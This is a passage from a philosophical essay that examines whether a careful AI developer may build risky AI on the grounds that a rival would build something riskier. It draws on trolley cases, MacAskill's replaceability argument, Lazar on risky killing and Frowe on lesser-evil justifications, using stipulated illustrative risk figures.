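Saving nineteen people only partly explains why Jim may shoot if there is a constraint against killing, as Christensen shows in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*. Suppose the captain had offered to spare all twenty if Jim killed someone in the next village, whom the soldiers had no plans to harm. Only one person would die, as before, but many deontologists who would let Jim shoot one of the twenty would forbid this. They think it matters that, in the original case, Jim's victim will die whatever he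 does.

The people whom AI endangers are not doomed in that sense. If the replacement has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, they have an 80 percent chance of surviving. A careful developer with a 15 percent risk might therefore kill people who would otherwise have lived. How likely this is depends on whether the two developers' systems would fail for the same reasons. The table shows two extremes.

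| What would happen | If the two systems fail for unrelated reasons | If the careful system fails only when the replacement's would too |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies whoever builds | 3% | 15% |
| Everyone dies only if the careful developer builds | 12% | 0% |
| Everyone dies only if the replacement builds | 17% | 5% |
| Everyone survives whoever builds | 68% | 80% |

In both columns, the careful developer lowers the risk from 20 percent to 15. But if the two developers' failures are unrelated, there is a 12 percent chance that the careful developer kills eight billion people who would have survived the replacement's attempt. If the careful developer would fail only when the replacement would too, anyone it killed would have died anyway, and its position is much closer to Jim's. This difference doesn't matter to someone who counts only expected deaths, but it does to someone who thinks Jim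 may shoot because his victim is doomed. The real case probably lies somewhere between the two columns, since rival companies use similar methods but make different mistakes.

The legal philosopher Victor Tadros removed the other nineteen villagers from the story. In his version, which Christensen reports, the soldier intends to kill one villager. If Jim does it for him, the soldier will give Jim some jellybeans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager is no worse off and Jim is slightly better off, but Tadros thinks it is "surely wrong for Jim to kill". If he is right, killing someone is not permissible just because that person would be killed anyway. Jim also needs a good reason, and a small personal gain is not one.

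A developer who relies on the no-difference version and makes a lot of money from its work looks uncomfortably like Jim with his jellybeans.

But Christensen points out that Jim can't get the jellybeans unless the villager dies, so he intends the death. An arms exporter, by contrast, gets paid when the weapons arrive, so his plan would succeed even if rebels blew them up the next day. An AI company's plans don't require anyone to die either, and a catastrophe would ruin those plans. Someone who thinks Jim acts wrongly only because he uses the villager's death as a means can therefore condemn him without condemning the company.

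Christensen sketches another objection that does not depend on intention. The exporter sees that a regime's victims are vulnerable and that other suppliers are willing to arm the regime, and treats this as an opportunity to make money, which Christensen calls exploitation. A funeral director also profits from death, but does so by easing the mourners' distress, while the exporter profits by contributing to the harm. Christensen thinks the objection has potential but does not develop it. It would count against an AI developer that gets rich while making no difference to the danger. A developer that lowers the danger can more plausibly be compared to the funeral director, although it earns its money mainly by selling powerful AI, the source of the danger.

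### Murder, surgery and nuclear weapons

In 2025, people argued about Anthropic in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the risks of AI. One commenter in the thread bluntly challenged the no-difference version, asking what positive difference it would make if Anthropic built a system that killed everyone a bit earlier than OpenAI would have.

One of the two main participants, who helps run the forum, compared AI companies to people building doomsday machines and thought that building one was wrong even if others were doing it too. He argued that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed.

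Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed. He was defending only the claim that a plan like Anthropic's could be permissible, not everything Anthropic did. He said that a person you decide not to kill usually stays alive, but if one company leaves the race, another may build the technology and everyone may die anyway. He also thought the word "murder" was confusing, because nobody at Anthropic intends to cause human extinction. He gave the example of a surgeon who operates on a patient with a deadly illness, where the operation might kill the patient but makes death less likely overall.

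The critic replied that a surgeon may not do this without the patient's consent. If the surgeon went ahead without it and the patient died, the family could sue or press for a murder charge. Nobody has asked the world's population to consent to the development of superintelligence.

Consent can't be the whole explanation, since surgeons operate on unconscious accident victims without asking them. They are allowed to because the patient cannot answer and would presumably agree. Most of the people AI endangers can answer, if only through their governments. Offered a choice between a 15 percent risk and a 20 percent risk, they would probably choose 15. But many would say they wanted neither company to build the technology, and preferring the less dangerous company does not give it permission. A rival also differs from an illness because it can change its mind about building the technology.

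Nanda's other main example was nuclear deterrence. A country that keeps nuclear weapons risks causing a nuclear winter, through provocation or a false alarm. Nanda favored mutual disarmament and promises not to strike first, but he did not think a country should disarm unilaterally. He thought that if the critic's rule required that, something was wrong with the rule. The critic was unsure. He thought unilateral disarmament might be right if nuclear winter threatened humanity's survival, and that a country that kept its weapons should at least campaign openly for everyone to disarm.

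This example supports a developer's case less than it appears to. If nuclear weapons protect a country, they do so by making its enemies afraid to use theirs. A careful developer's progress does not frighten its rivals into stopping, and the models of the race suggest it may make them hurry. The comparison would work better for a developer whose presence restrained the others.

Nanda eventually proposed a general exception to the rule against building dangerous machines. It would apply when a terrible outcome may well happen anyway and someone believes, after allowing for bias and overconfidence, that they can make it less likely. That person would be permitted to act even if doing so increased the danger in other ways.

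The critic then described two kinds of AI company that he might regard as only "morally murky". The first would announce loudly that it might be building a doomsday machine, ask the public to shut down its whole industry, and lobby hard for that. The other would promise never to develop frontier AI and would use its position to raise awareness of the danger. Nanda concluded that he and the critic agreed in principle and were "just arguing over price". Another participant said Nanda had missed the point, because a company that publicly asks people to stop it is doing something like asking for their consent. Nanda found this much more reasonable, although he doubted that governments' decisions reflect the informed wishes of their citizens.

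The critic still felt misunderstood. His main concern was that people should not trust their own calculations in favor of crossing a moral line. But he had also said that he ultimately judges things by their consequences and wants strict rules because people predict consequences badly. Nanda replied that in that case they disagreed only about which rules have the best consequences. That is a fair reply to the critic, but it does not answer someone who thinks killing Bob is wrong because of what it does to Bob, however accurate your predictions are.

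The blogger Scott Alexander ran into a similar difficulty when he tried to define such constraints in *What Deontological Bars?*. He looked for a rule that would allow Ukraine to keep its army but forbid him to publish lies for a good cause. The best he found forbids anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm against it has broken down so badly that your enemies would exploit your restraint. He tentatively concluded that supporting the least irresponsible AI company breaks no constraint, because so many people already work for AI companies. He admitted that the same reasoning would let someone become a concentration camp guard on the grounds that he would be slightly less brutal than his colleagues.

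A rule that people follow only because everyone benefits when others follow it too may lose its point once enough people stop. But a duty owed to a particular person does not lapse because others violate it. If some guards beat a prisoner, the other guards still owe it to him not to join in.

### MacAskill's case for taking the job

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, gave the fullest defense of taking jobs that other people would do anyway. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), he asked which careers people have most altruistic reason to choose if they might earn a lot in order to give most of it away, leaving aside what they are obliged to do. He argued that a well-paid but "morally controversial" career, such as working for an oil or arms company, is often better than a harmless one that pays less.

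MacAskill's main example is Sophie, who could take an engineering job at a petrochemical company. Many people want the job, so somebody else will take it if she doesn't. She will probably cause no more carbon emissions than that person would, and may cause less because she cares about the harm. Nobody is therefore worse off if she takes the job, and the people she donates to are better off. MacAskill argued that the world's poorest people would all tell her to accept if she asked them and they understood the situation. He compared her to Jim, who makes nobody worse off by shooting a villager who would have died anyway.

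MacAskill saw that this comparison often fails because a replacement would have harmed different people. A trader who speculates on wheat may hurt poor families whom another trader would not have hurt. In such cases he relied on the trader not intending the harm. If she does less harm than her replacement would have done, she is like someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people toward one. If she does as much harm or more, she is like a pilot who bombs a munitions factory to shorten a war, knowing that some civilians nearby will die. The benefit then has to be much greater than the harm, and MacAskill did not think it right to kill 100 civilians to save 101 others.

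MacAskill also had an answer to Williams. He argued that many young people have no deep convictions against the careers in question, so taking such a job does not threaten their integrity. Others are mistaken in their objections. If Sophie objects to oil companies because she wants to limit climate change, and working for one would help her do that, she should revise her objection. Friedrich Engels hated working for the textile firm his father co-owned but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thought Engels showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving.

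MacAskill's most persuasive example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. He ran them less efficiently than a replacement would have and used the money he made to save 1,200 Jews. Almost everyone admires him for it. Anyone who thinks people may never take part in a wrong that others would commit anyway has to explain what Schindler did wrong.

This argument supports a careful AI developer that fully replaces its rival. Everyone's risk falls from 20 percent to 15, just as every villager's risk would fall from certainty to 5 percent if Jim chose his victim by lot. The support is weaker if the developer only partly replaces its rival. In the worked example, the careful developer's own system adds 7.5 percentage points of risk, while the rival's contribution falls from 27 points to 17.5. The developer has created a new danger in the hope that its system will arrive before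 the rival's. This is closer to the bombing case, in which the benefit has to be much greater than the harm.

MacAskill also did not think that being replaceable was enough to justify a career, which makes his argument harder to extend. He refused to defend "reprehensible" careers, such as those of a hit man, a concentration camp guard or a child trafficker, even though a gang can replace a hit man as easily as an oil company can replace an engineer. His reasons were partly practical, since a decent person probably couldn't do such work and attempting it would discredit the idea of earning to give. He also thought that the moral reasons against these careers, apart from their results, were much stronger.

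He was not writing about AI, and it is hard to know whether he would have defended a job that carries a 15 percent risk of killing everyone. Like the careers he did defend, it is legal and nobody in it intends harm. But the oil engineer he discusses does only a small amount of harm to each person, while an AI catastrophe would kill more people than all the hit men in history have.

He also considered the danger that people who take lucrative jobs will adopt their colleagues' values and keep the money. He suggested that they announce their intentions publicly or legally commit to giving. A company can change in the same way. If commercial pressure made the careful developer as careless as its rival, its risk would rise to 20 percent and its only remaining defense would be the no-difference version.

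80,000 Hours, the careers organization that MacAskill co-founded, soon became more cautious. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it pointed out that even if half of the harm you seem to do in a very harmful job would have happened without you, the other half is still a lot. An employer might also fail to find anyone else. And the person who gets a job is usually better at it than the runner-up, which in a harmful job can mean doing more harm. In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (2017), Todd and MacAskill argued that people should almost never choose work that does serious harm directly, even when it seems likely to do more good than harm.

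### Keeping one's hands clean

Defenders of George's employer can still say that his refusal helps nobody. The zealous man gets the job, the weapons arrive sooner, and more people may die. On this view, George puts his clear conscience ahead of their lives, and so does a careful AI developer who abstains in the simple example, where abstaining leads to 400 million more expected deaths.

This charge troubles many deontologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some of their theories as requiring each of us to "keep our own moral house in order", and it calls the moral unattractiveness of this focus on oneself a fundamental worry.

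Williams considered the same charge against Jim. A utilitarian might call Jim's refusal to shoot self-indulgent squeamishness, and Williams admitted that the accusation can be unnerving. But if Jim recoils because he thinks that shooting an innocent man is wrong, calling him squeamish treats his moral judgment as an unpleasant sensation without showing that it is mistaken. This is a good reply, although Jim still has to explain why shooting would be wrong.

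One explanation appeals to the victims instead of the agent. In a doctoral thesis, Bruns (2021) argued that constraints protect each person's moral standing, and that this standing matters more than what might happen to people. If that is right, a chemist who refuses to develop nerve gas may be thinking of the people who would breathe it, not of himself.

This answer works well for Protagonist, who would have to kill somebody who was in no danger. It works less well when the agent would reduce the danger to the people the constraint protects. If a developer refuses for the sake of those people, they might reasonably reply that they would have preferred the 15 percent risk. A deontologist can answer that these people have a claim against both companies and that their preference does not waive it. But most deontologists think Jim may shoot, and they would find it hard to praise a developer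 that could certainly have lowered everyone's risk and refused only to avoid being involved. The clean-hands charge is fair against such a developer, but not against one that refuses because it doubts that its involvement would reduce the danger, or because its system might kill people who would have survived the rival's.

### A risk of death that nobody intends

An AI developer might argue that its case differs from those of George, Jim and the others. Jim kills somebody deliberately, whereas the developer takes a risk and hopes that nobody will die, so a constraint on killing may not apply to the developer.

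Some deontologists would agree. They think constraints forbid only intending certain evils, whether as an end or as a means. If you merely foresee or risk a death, good enough results can justify what you do. On this view, the developer faces no such constraint, so the replacement defense only has to pass an ordinary comparison of benefits and harms.

*Risky Killing* (Lazar 2017) describes a case that makes it hard to accept that constraints cover only what people intend. Allie, a demolition worker, wants to clear a building site for an ordinary commercial purpose. She is certain that Bruce is trapped inside the building, and she blows it up anyway. She does not intend his death, and her plan would have gone just as well if he had been somewhere else, so on this view she has broken no constraint. A deontologist who holds this view could still object that the profit was too small to justify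 killing him, but would have to admit that a large enough profit would have justified it.

Other deontologists define killing by what a person causes, intended or not. On their view, a developer whose system wiped out humanity would have killed everyone. Some make an exception for hastening a death that is about to happen anyway, as when a rescuer cuts the rope to a falling climber who is dragging him down. The developer can't use this exception unless everyone was about to die anyway, and a 20 percent risk of extinction from a rival's system does not meet that condition.

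But a constraint can't forbid every risk of death. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* mentions people who drive to the shops, knowingly endangering others for a trivial gain. The LessWrong post *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, instead uses driving to argue that a constraint against helping a dangerous company applies only to people who believe the company is likely to cause great harm. That would exempt an executive who sincerely thinks AI is safe, but not developers who offer the replacement defense, since they have already said that the danger is serious.

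The obvious solution, allowing risks below some limit and forbidding those above it, causes problems wherever the exact limit is set. If it were 1 percent, ten acts with a risk of 0.9 percent each would be permissible, although together they carry a risk of more than 8 percent. Lazar argues in *In dubious battle* that a fixed limit like the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt" faces insurmountable objections. But the careful developer's 15 percent is nowhere near the borderline. Someone who loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger for a bet imposes a risk of about 17 percent. Most people will think he wronged the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire and he hoped it wouldn't.

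Another approach is to treat a 15 percent chance of killing someone as 15 percent of the wrong of killing them. Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that deontologists should reject this multiplication. Someone who doesn't know whether he will kill is choosing a different act from someone who knows that he will, so we can't work out how wrong the risky act is by discounting the wrong of killing. If Tenenbaum is right, the 1.2 billion expected deaths do not measure how badly the developer treats people, and the 400 million lives the developer expects to save do not show that it treats them well.

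The number of people at risk may matter less than it seems. *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (Aboodi and colleagues, 2019) defends the view that constraints apply person by person. Courts that convict thousands of people will foreseeably punish some who are innocent, but they need not break a constraint if the evidence against each defendant was strong enough. An AI developer can't make a similar argument, because a 15 percent risk of death for each of the eight billion people is not small.

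Lazar argues in *Risky Killing* that when an act does kill an innocent person, the wrong is graver the more likely the death was. In another version of Allie's story, she hears a voice that could be a television, and there is an 80 percent chance that someone is inside the building. By going ahead, she shows that she values avoiding an innocent death at no more than 1.25 times her profit. If the building had been checked and the chance were only 1 percent, she could go ahead while valuing it at up to 100 times her profit. The higher the risk she accepts, the less respect she shows for the person she kills.

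By the same arithmetic, a developer that accepts a 15 percent risk values everyone's survival at no more than about seven times what it gains. But that calculation assumes that nobody would be in danger if the developer abstained. A developer that expects a rival to impose a 20 percent risk can choose to impose a 15 percent risk instead because it values people's lives highly. The replacement defense therefore answers the charge of disrespect, at least for a developer that has good evidence about its rival and would stop if the rival did.

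Lazar also argues that people have an interest in security, which he defines as avoiding wrongful harm reliably rather than by luck. Allie makes Bruce less secure because she would have gone ahead at any risk up to 80 percent. This argument is harder for the developer to answer, because if a five-point improvement is enough to justify a 15 percent risk when the rival's is 20, it seems enough to justify an 85 percent risk when the rival's is 90. Unless the developer also accepts some upper limit, the risk it is willing to impose on people depends on how careless its rival is.

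## When taking part can be the lesser evil

Most deontologists accept that preventing a much greater harm can justify infringing somebody's rights, and philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification. A developer that relies on it can admit that imposing a 15 percent risk of death on people infringes their rights. It then has to show that the danger from its rival is serious enough to override those rights.

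### What the justification requires

The usual illustration is a runaway trolley heading toward five people. A bystander can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Most people think it is permissible for her to do this, although the workman has done nothing wrong and has not agreed to die.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains how this differs from choosing the better result. The workman keeps his right not to be killed even when the bystander overrides it, so the harm she prevents must be substantially greater than the harm she causes. Killing one person to save two would produce a better result, but the difference might not be large enough. Many people also think anyone who infringes a right in this way owes the victim compensation.

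Killing a murderous attacker in self-defense has a different justification. On the usual view, the attacker has lost his right not to be killed, so his victim need not save more lives than she takes. The people an AI developer endangers have not attacked anyone, so the developer can't use this justification.

*The Limits of Self-Defense* applies the test to someone who can save his own life only by doing something that will also kill an innocent bystander. The act is disproportionate because the harm to the bystander would have to be substantially less than the harm prevented, and one death is not substantially less bad than another. The harm must also be necessary, meaning that no less harmful way of preventing the threat is available. Whether a developer has such an alternative is a large, separate question.

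Many deontologists think it also matters how the agent brings about the harm. They consider harm harder to justify if the agent causes it rather than allows it, intends it rather than produces it as a side effect, or does it rather than enables someone else to do it. The distinction about intention favors the developer, which hopes nobody will die. The other two count against it, because the system that might kill everyone would be its own.

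Not every benefit can help to outweigh the harm, either. Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, imagines a surgeon who drives through town at 200 miles an hour because he has promised his wife to be home by six. He knows he may kill a pedestrian but reasons that he could use the victim's organs to save a dying patient. Rodin thinks the surgeon acts wrongly even if he is right about the patient, because a benefit that comes from an unintended harm can't offset that harm. If he were hurrying to collect his wife so that she could perform a lifesaving operation, the patient's survival could count toward outweighing the harm.

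By this principle, an AI developer may count the reduction in the risk its rival poses, which it is trying to achieve, and the medical advances it hopes for. But it may not count the chance that a limited disaster caused by its own system would frighten governments into regulating the industry.

### Anne's gun

The trolley case is a poor analogy for the replacement defense in one respect. The workman is in no danger until the bystander turns the trolley toward him, and he gains nothing from her decision, whereas the people a careful developer endangers are already in danger from its rival.

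Christensen's marketplace case is a closer match. Anne throws Chris a gun so that he won't shoot a terrorist with Ben's, which is less accurate. Christensen stipulates that Chris ought not to shoot with either gun, because the harm to bystanders would be excessive relative to the good he would probably do. Anne therefore helps Chris to do something wrong. She can't prevent it with less harm, since she has good reason to think that shooting Ben or Chris would do more harm in the long run.

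Christensen still thinks she has a lesser-evil justification, because the innocent people her gun may harm are the same people she is trying to protect. He admits that she may change who gets hurt, since Chris might fire a moment earlier with her gun and hit someone who would otherwise have escaped unharmed. But by reducing the total number of victims, she makes each person in the crowd less likely to be one.

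This makes Anne's case the strongest model for the replacement defense. She takes part in a wrong and contributes to innocent deaths, yet she sacrifices nobody to benefit others. Suppose a shot from Ben's gun would kill four people on average and a shot from Anne's would kill three, the same ratio as the 20 percent and 15 percent risks in the simplest AI example. It still seems permissible for Anne to throw her gun, although three people will probably die from it and she saves only one.

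However, Ben keeps his gun if Anne throws hers, whereas a developer that joins a race does not remove its rival. A version that matches the worked example has a crowd of 100 people. If Anne does nothing, there is a 90 percent chance that Ben throws his gun, and a shot from it would kill 30 people on average. If Anne throws hers, Ben will certainly throw his too, and Chris will use whichever reaches him first. Half the time that is Anne's gun, which kills 15 people on average. The other half it is Ben's, which kills 35 on average because he threw it so hastily that he knocked the sight out of line. Anne's throw therefore lowers the expected number of deaths from 27 to 25.

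In this version, it is much less obvious that Anne is permitted to throw her gun. She makes the shooting certain and Ben's gun more dangerous in order to save two people on average. Anyone who doubts that she may do this should have the same doubt about the developer in the worked example, who is in the same position.

Anne also leaves the shooting to Chris, while the developer builds the dangerous system directly. People who think enabling harm is easier to justify than doing it will find Anne easier to defend than the developer. But this difference probably isn't decisive, because the crowd would benefit just as much if Anne fired her own gun only because Ben would otherwise have fired his.

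A more troubling difference is that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone or nobody, and could happen only once. If many people faced Anne's choice in many markets, we could eventually tell from the number of casualties whether throwing the better gun helped. But an AI developer whose system killed nobody could claim to have made the world safer even if it had not.

### The ratio of harm prevented to harm caused

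In the worked example, the developer's system adds 7.5 percentage points of risk, but joining the race lowers the risk from its rival's system by 9.5 points. Across eight billion people, the developer causes 600 million expected deaths and prevents 760 million.

That is about 1.27 deaths prevented for each one caused, compared with five in the trolley case. Even this ratio may be too favorable to the developer, because it subtracts the risk from the rival's extra haste from the risk the developer removes, instead of adding it to the risk the developer imposes. If the developer is responsible for the 2.5 points that the haste adds, it imposes 10 points and removes 12, and the ratio falls to 1.2.

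To reach five to one, the developer would have to build a much safer system, even if it were right about its rival. Its own system poses 7.5 points of risk, so it would have to remove 37.5 points, and the rival poses only 27. The risk from its own system could be no more than 5.4 percent if it pushed its rival out completely, or 3.8 percent if it merely joined the race.

The trolley case seems to demand such a high ratio because the workman loses his life so that other people can keep theirs. In the worked example, nobody gives up anything for anyone else, since each person's risk of death falls from 27 percent to 25. A patient choosing between treatments with those death rates would take the safer one without asking whether it prevented five deaths for each one it caused. A much lower ratio therefore seems sufficient, at least in principle, when the same people bear both risks.

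A critic can reply that the developer's system may still kill people who, like the workman, would otherwise have lived. If the two systems would fail for unrelated reasons, about 5.5 of the developer's 7.5 points are the risk of killing people who would have survived the rival's system.

The reply has some force, but it also applies to Anne. Chris may use her gun to kill someone who would have escaped a shot from Ben's unharmed. Most people who accept her reason for throwing it will still accept it after learning this, because she gave that person a better chance of surviving. The critic has good reason to ask for more than a tiny improvement, but not to ask for five to one.

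Fried (2012), in *What does matter?*, objects to drawing any lessons from trolley cases. She argues that principles derived from them can't be applied to socially useful activities that put unidentified people at risk, and that such activities account for almost all harm to others outside crime. Building AI is more like these activities than like the trolley case. If Fried is right, the five-to-one ratio is of little use in judging AI. But society would still need a standard for acceptable risks, and the standards it uses for cars and factories don't allow anyone to expose the whole population to a 15 percent risk of death.

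A ratio well above one also matters in practice because it leaves room for error. If the bystander at the switch has miscounted and there are only three people on the main track, she still saves more people than she kills. The developer has a much smaller margin. If its own system's risk is 19 percent instead of 15, joining the race saves nobody. If the true risk could be twice its estimate, the developer should join only if that estimate is below 9.5 percent.

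The right ratio for people who bear both risks therefore seems to be between one and five, and it should be higher when the estimates are less reliable. The worked example is near the bottom of that range. A developer in that position can say that it expects to make people safer, but that is a weak answer to anyone who thinks those people's rights also matter.

### Consent, bias, irreversible harm and the rival's choice

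Nobody has agreed to bear the risk the developer creates. A defender can answer that the workman didn't agree either, and that a lesser-evil justification is needed only when the victim hasn't consented. This is a good answer if the objection is only that nobody consented. But the developer, unlike the bystander, has had years in which people could have told it to stop.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers think that a rescuer may not use force on behalf of someone who validly refuses it. When members of a group disagree, one proposal is not to count the benefit to those who refuse. In one example, an attacker is sawing through the cable of an elevator with five people inside. A rescuer can kill the attacker with a grenade, but the blast will also kill an innocent bystander. The example assumes that saving five people would justify the bystander's death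 but saving four would not. If even one of the five refuses, the rescuer may not throw the grenade.

Applied to AI, this proposal would be very demanding. If a person refused, their share of the 9.5-point benefit would no longer count, but the developer would still be imposing 7.5 points of risk on them. If more than about a fifth of the world's population refused, the harm would outweigh the benefits that counted. Since the benefits have to exceed the harm by a good margin, even fewer refusals would be enough for the justification to fail.

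The defender has two answers. First, the proposal lets a minority veto protection that everyone else wants, which many people find hard to accept. Second, someone who says "nobody should build this" is asking for something a single company can't provide, which isn't the same as refusing a reduction in risk from 27 percent to 25. The second answer is better, but it assumes that the company has correctly judged what it can and can't achieve.

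The estimates also come from a company that makes money by building AI. Rodin lists three reasons why people who use force in self-defense often get it wrong: they act quickly, their own interests are at stake, and they lack information. An AI developer has more time than someone under attack, but its interests are also at stake and it also lacks information. Anne makes no profit from throwing her gun, whereas a developer keeps its investors and its reason to exist if it exaggerates its rival's carelessness or underestimates its own.

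A defender can fairly point out that a biased person may still be right and that a decision to abstain also relies on estimates. But this bias, unlike ordinary uncertainty, always pushes in the same direction, which strengthens the case for a wide margin. An advantage of two percentage points could easily come from wishful thinking.

The harm would also be irreversible. Rodin thinks it may be right to burn an acre of someone's land to stop a wildfire from destroying five acres, partly because the owner can claim compensation afterward. People who are killed can't be compensated, so he thinks we have been too willing to excuse the unintended killing of civilians in war, although he accepts that some acts that foreseeably kill innocent people are justified. If an AI system killed everyone, there would also be nobody left to pay compensation or to learn from the mistake.

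The defender answers that a catastrophe caused by the rival would be just as permanent. The bystander can't compensate the workman either, and most people still think she may turn the trolley. This answers the point about compensation, because the losses on each side are of the same kind, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about mistakes. In the worked example, abstaining leaves a 10 percent chance that nobody builds the technology, and joining removes it. The 27 percent figure already accounts for that chance, but only if the developer has estimated it correctly.

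The remaining obstacle is that the rival can choose to stop, whereas the trolley will hit the five unless someone turns it. It is strange to justify endangering people by pointing to a wrong that someone else has not yet committed.

Anne's case is the defender's best answer, because her act seems permissible even though Ben and Chris are free agents. Some philosophers think that preventing a wrong counts for more than preventing an accident. In the encyclopedia's example of this view, a rescuer may cause more harm to innocent people while saving victims from an arsonist's fire than from one started by lightning. If they are right, the rival's freedom slightly strengthens the developer's case.

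But a rival is a free agent, so its choices are harder to predict than a trolley's path, and the developer may have influenced them. Rodin describes a man who provokes a mentally impaired person into attacking him so that he can kill the attacker and plead self-defense. The man is not permitted to kill him, although he would have been if a third party had provoked the attack. Rodin thinks that responsibility for a threat also affects lesser-evil justifications. If a developer's earlier products drew its rival into the race, the developer helped create some of the danger it now offers to reduce.

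A defender can reply that a person who starts a fire still ought to help put it out. That is true, so a developer's past recklessness doesn't settle what it should do now. But the reply doesn't defend a developer whose next step would increase the danger. In the worked example, the rival is hastier because this developer has joined, so the developer can't count that haste as part of the danger that existed beforehand.

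### Whether building could be a duty

AI developers usually claim only that they may build. If a lesser-evil justification succeeds, some philosophers would go further and say that they must.

The philosopher Helen Frowe (2018), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, argues that people who have a lesser-evil justification for harming someone to save others ordinarily have a duty to act on it. Frowe starts from the duty to rescue, which requires people to prevent harm to others if they can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable burden. In the trolley case, a bystander can prevent more harm than she causes by flipping a switch that turns the trolley towards a workman. The bystander infringes the workman's right but does not violate it, because she has a justification for overriding it. Flipping the switch is also little burden to her, so Frowe concludes that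 she must do it, even though this means killing an innocent man.

Most deontologists think the bystander may turn the trolley or leave it alone. Some reply to Frowe that turning it does violate the workman's rights. Others say that becoming a killer is itself an unreasonable burden. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, accept neither reply. They think Frowe starts from a mistaken account of when people have a duty to prevent harm.

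Frowe concedes that if the reasons for and against turning the trolley were exactly equal, the bystander could do either. She can treat this as a rare exception, because a slight change in the reasons would make one choice obligatory. If turning the trolley would save five lives and also a sixth person's leg, for example, the bystander would have to turn it. Her opponents need both choices to be permissible in a wider range of cases, whether turning the trolley would save five people, six or seven.

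Gordon-Solmon and Pummer get this range by arguing that reasons can be roughly balanced without being exactly equal. Someone choosing between two nearly identical law firms should take the one that pays slightly more. But a person torn between a career in law and one in philosophy may stay torn even if the law firm raises its offer a little. They think the choice between saving lives and respecting the workman's right is more like the choice between careers, so a sixth life matters a great deal but need not settle it.

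A simple model illustrates the idea. If saving N lives is enough to make it permissible to infringe one person's right, then saving more than M times N lives makes it a duty. In the example, M is five, and N is three for turning the trolley but 100 for pushing the workman in front of it, because using someone's body to stop the trolley infringes a more stringent right. The last row of the table applies the same multiplier to the AI case. There, purely for illustration, N is set at 1.2 deaths prevented for each one caused when the same people bear both risks.

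| Deaths prevented for each one caused | Wrong to act | Free to choose | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the trolley | Fewer than 3 | 3 to 15 | More than 15 |
| Pushing the workman | Fewer than 100 | 100 to 500 | More than 500 |
| Building AI | Fewer than 1.2 | 1.2 to 6 | More than 6 |

With a ratio of 1.27, the careful developer is free to build or to abstain. If it replaced its rival completely, it would have a duty to build only if its own system's risk were below 4.5 percent. On Frowe's view, almost every figure that makes building permissible also makes it a duty, so its two-point advantage would oblige the developer to build.

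If a careful company had a duty to take part, staying out would fail the people it could have protected, and the profits it would lose by taking part would rarely excuse it. Its engineers might have a better excuse. Frowe argues in *Help! The Ethics of Rescue* that the duty to rescue is limited because there are limits to how far people must use themselves as a means for the benefit of others. An engineer could perhaps appeal to those limits if taking part meant giving years of her life to work she hates.

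Frowe's view also affects what other people may do to stop the developer. Suppose the workman can save himself by jamming the switch, which would harm nobody directly but leave the five to die. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks the workman may jam it. Frowe disagrees, because she thinks the bystander has a duty to turn the trolley. By her reasoning, a government that shut down only the careful developer would be blocking a rescue. But a government that stopped both companies would prevent more harm than the developer could, so the developer could not object that it was blocking a rescue.

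The dispute continues. *Must we turn the trolley?* (Graham, 2023) also defends the view that turning the trolley is optional, and *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options* (Gordon-Solmon, 2023) develops three compatible accounts of why it might be. For AI, rough balance is more convincing than a strict duty. If a developer may abstain when joining would lower everyone's risk by two points, it is hard to believe that abstaining becomes wrong at two and a half. Frowe's conclusion is more plausible when the advantage is very large. If a rival's system were almost certain to kill everyone, and a careful developer could replace it with one that was almost certainly safe, refusing to build would be very hard to defend.

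## Whether the developer had a less dangerous option

Suppose Anne throws Chris her gun so that he won't use Ben's less accurate one. If she could have emptied the market by setting off a fire alarm, throwing him the gun would be wrong, even though hers would kill fewer people than Ben's. Under what philosophers call the necessity requirement, you may not harm anyone to prevent a threat if you could prevent it with less harm. Criminal law has a similar rule.

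To judge whether an act is proportionate, we compare its results with the results of not doing it. In the worked example, that meant comparing a 25 percent risk if the careful developer joins the race with a 27 percent risk if it abstains. Necessity requires a different comparison, between the act and other ways of preventing the same threat. A developer whose work is proportionate may still fail the necessity requirement, because racing and closing down are not its only options.

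### Whose options count

*Necessity and Other-Defence*, a paper on defensive force, distinguishes two readings of the necessity requirement. On the agent-centered reading, each person must choose the least harmful of their own options, regardless of what anyone else could do. On the target-centered reading, nobody should suffer more harm than is needed to stop the threat, so other people's options count too.

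Suppose X can stop an attack by doing either ten or five units of harm, and Y can stop the same attack by doing either four or three. On the agent-centered reading, X may do five units of harm. On the target-centered reading, no one may do more than three units, so X must let Y stop the attack.

The paper defends the target-centered reading with a case about a careful driver who loses control of his car through no fault of his own. A pedestrian in the car's path can save himself by destroying it with a grenade, which would kill the driver. But a rescuer is going to press a button that raises spikes from the road and bursts the tires, which would only injure the driver. It seems wrong for the pedestrian to throw the grenade, yet the agent-centered reading allows it because it is his only defense.

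The paper also argues that what you must do to stop an attacker always depends partly on luck, such as whether he has a weak knee or whether you happen to be carrying a weapon. You control none of this, so there is no good reason to ignore the presence of a rescuer just because you don't control that either.

*Necessity and Other-Defence* argues that affirming your own standing is a goal separate from stopping the attack, to be weighed when judging proportionality. This is its reply to the objection that people have a special interest in defending themselves instead of relying on others. A company may likewise want to be the one that gets AI right, but that ambition does not protect anybody.

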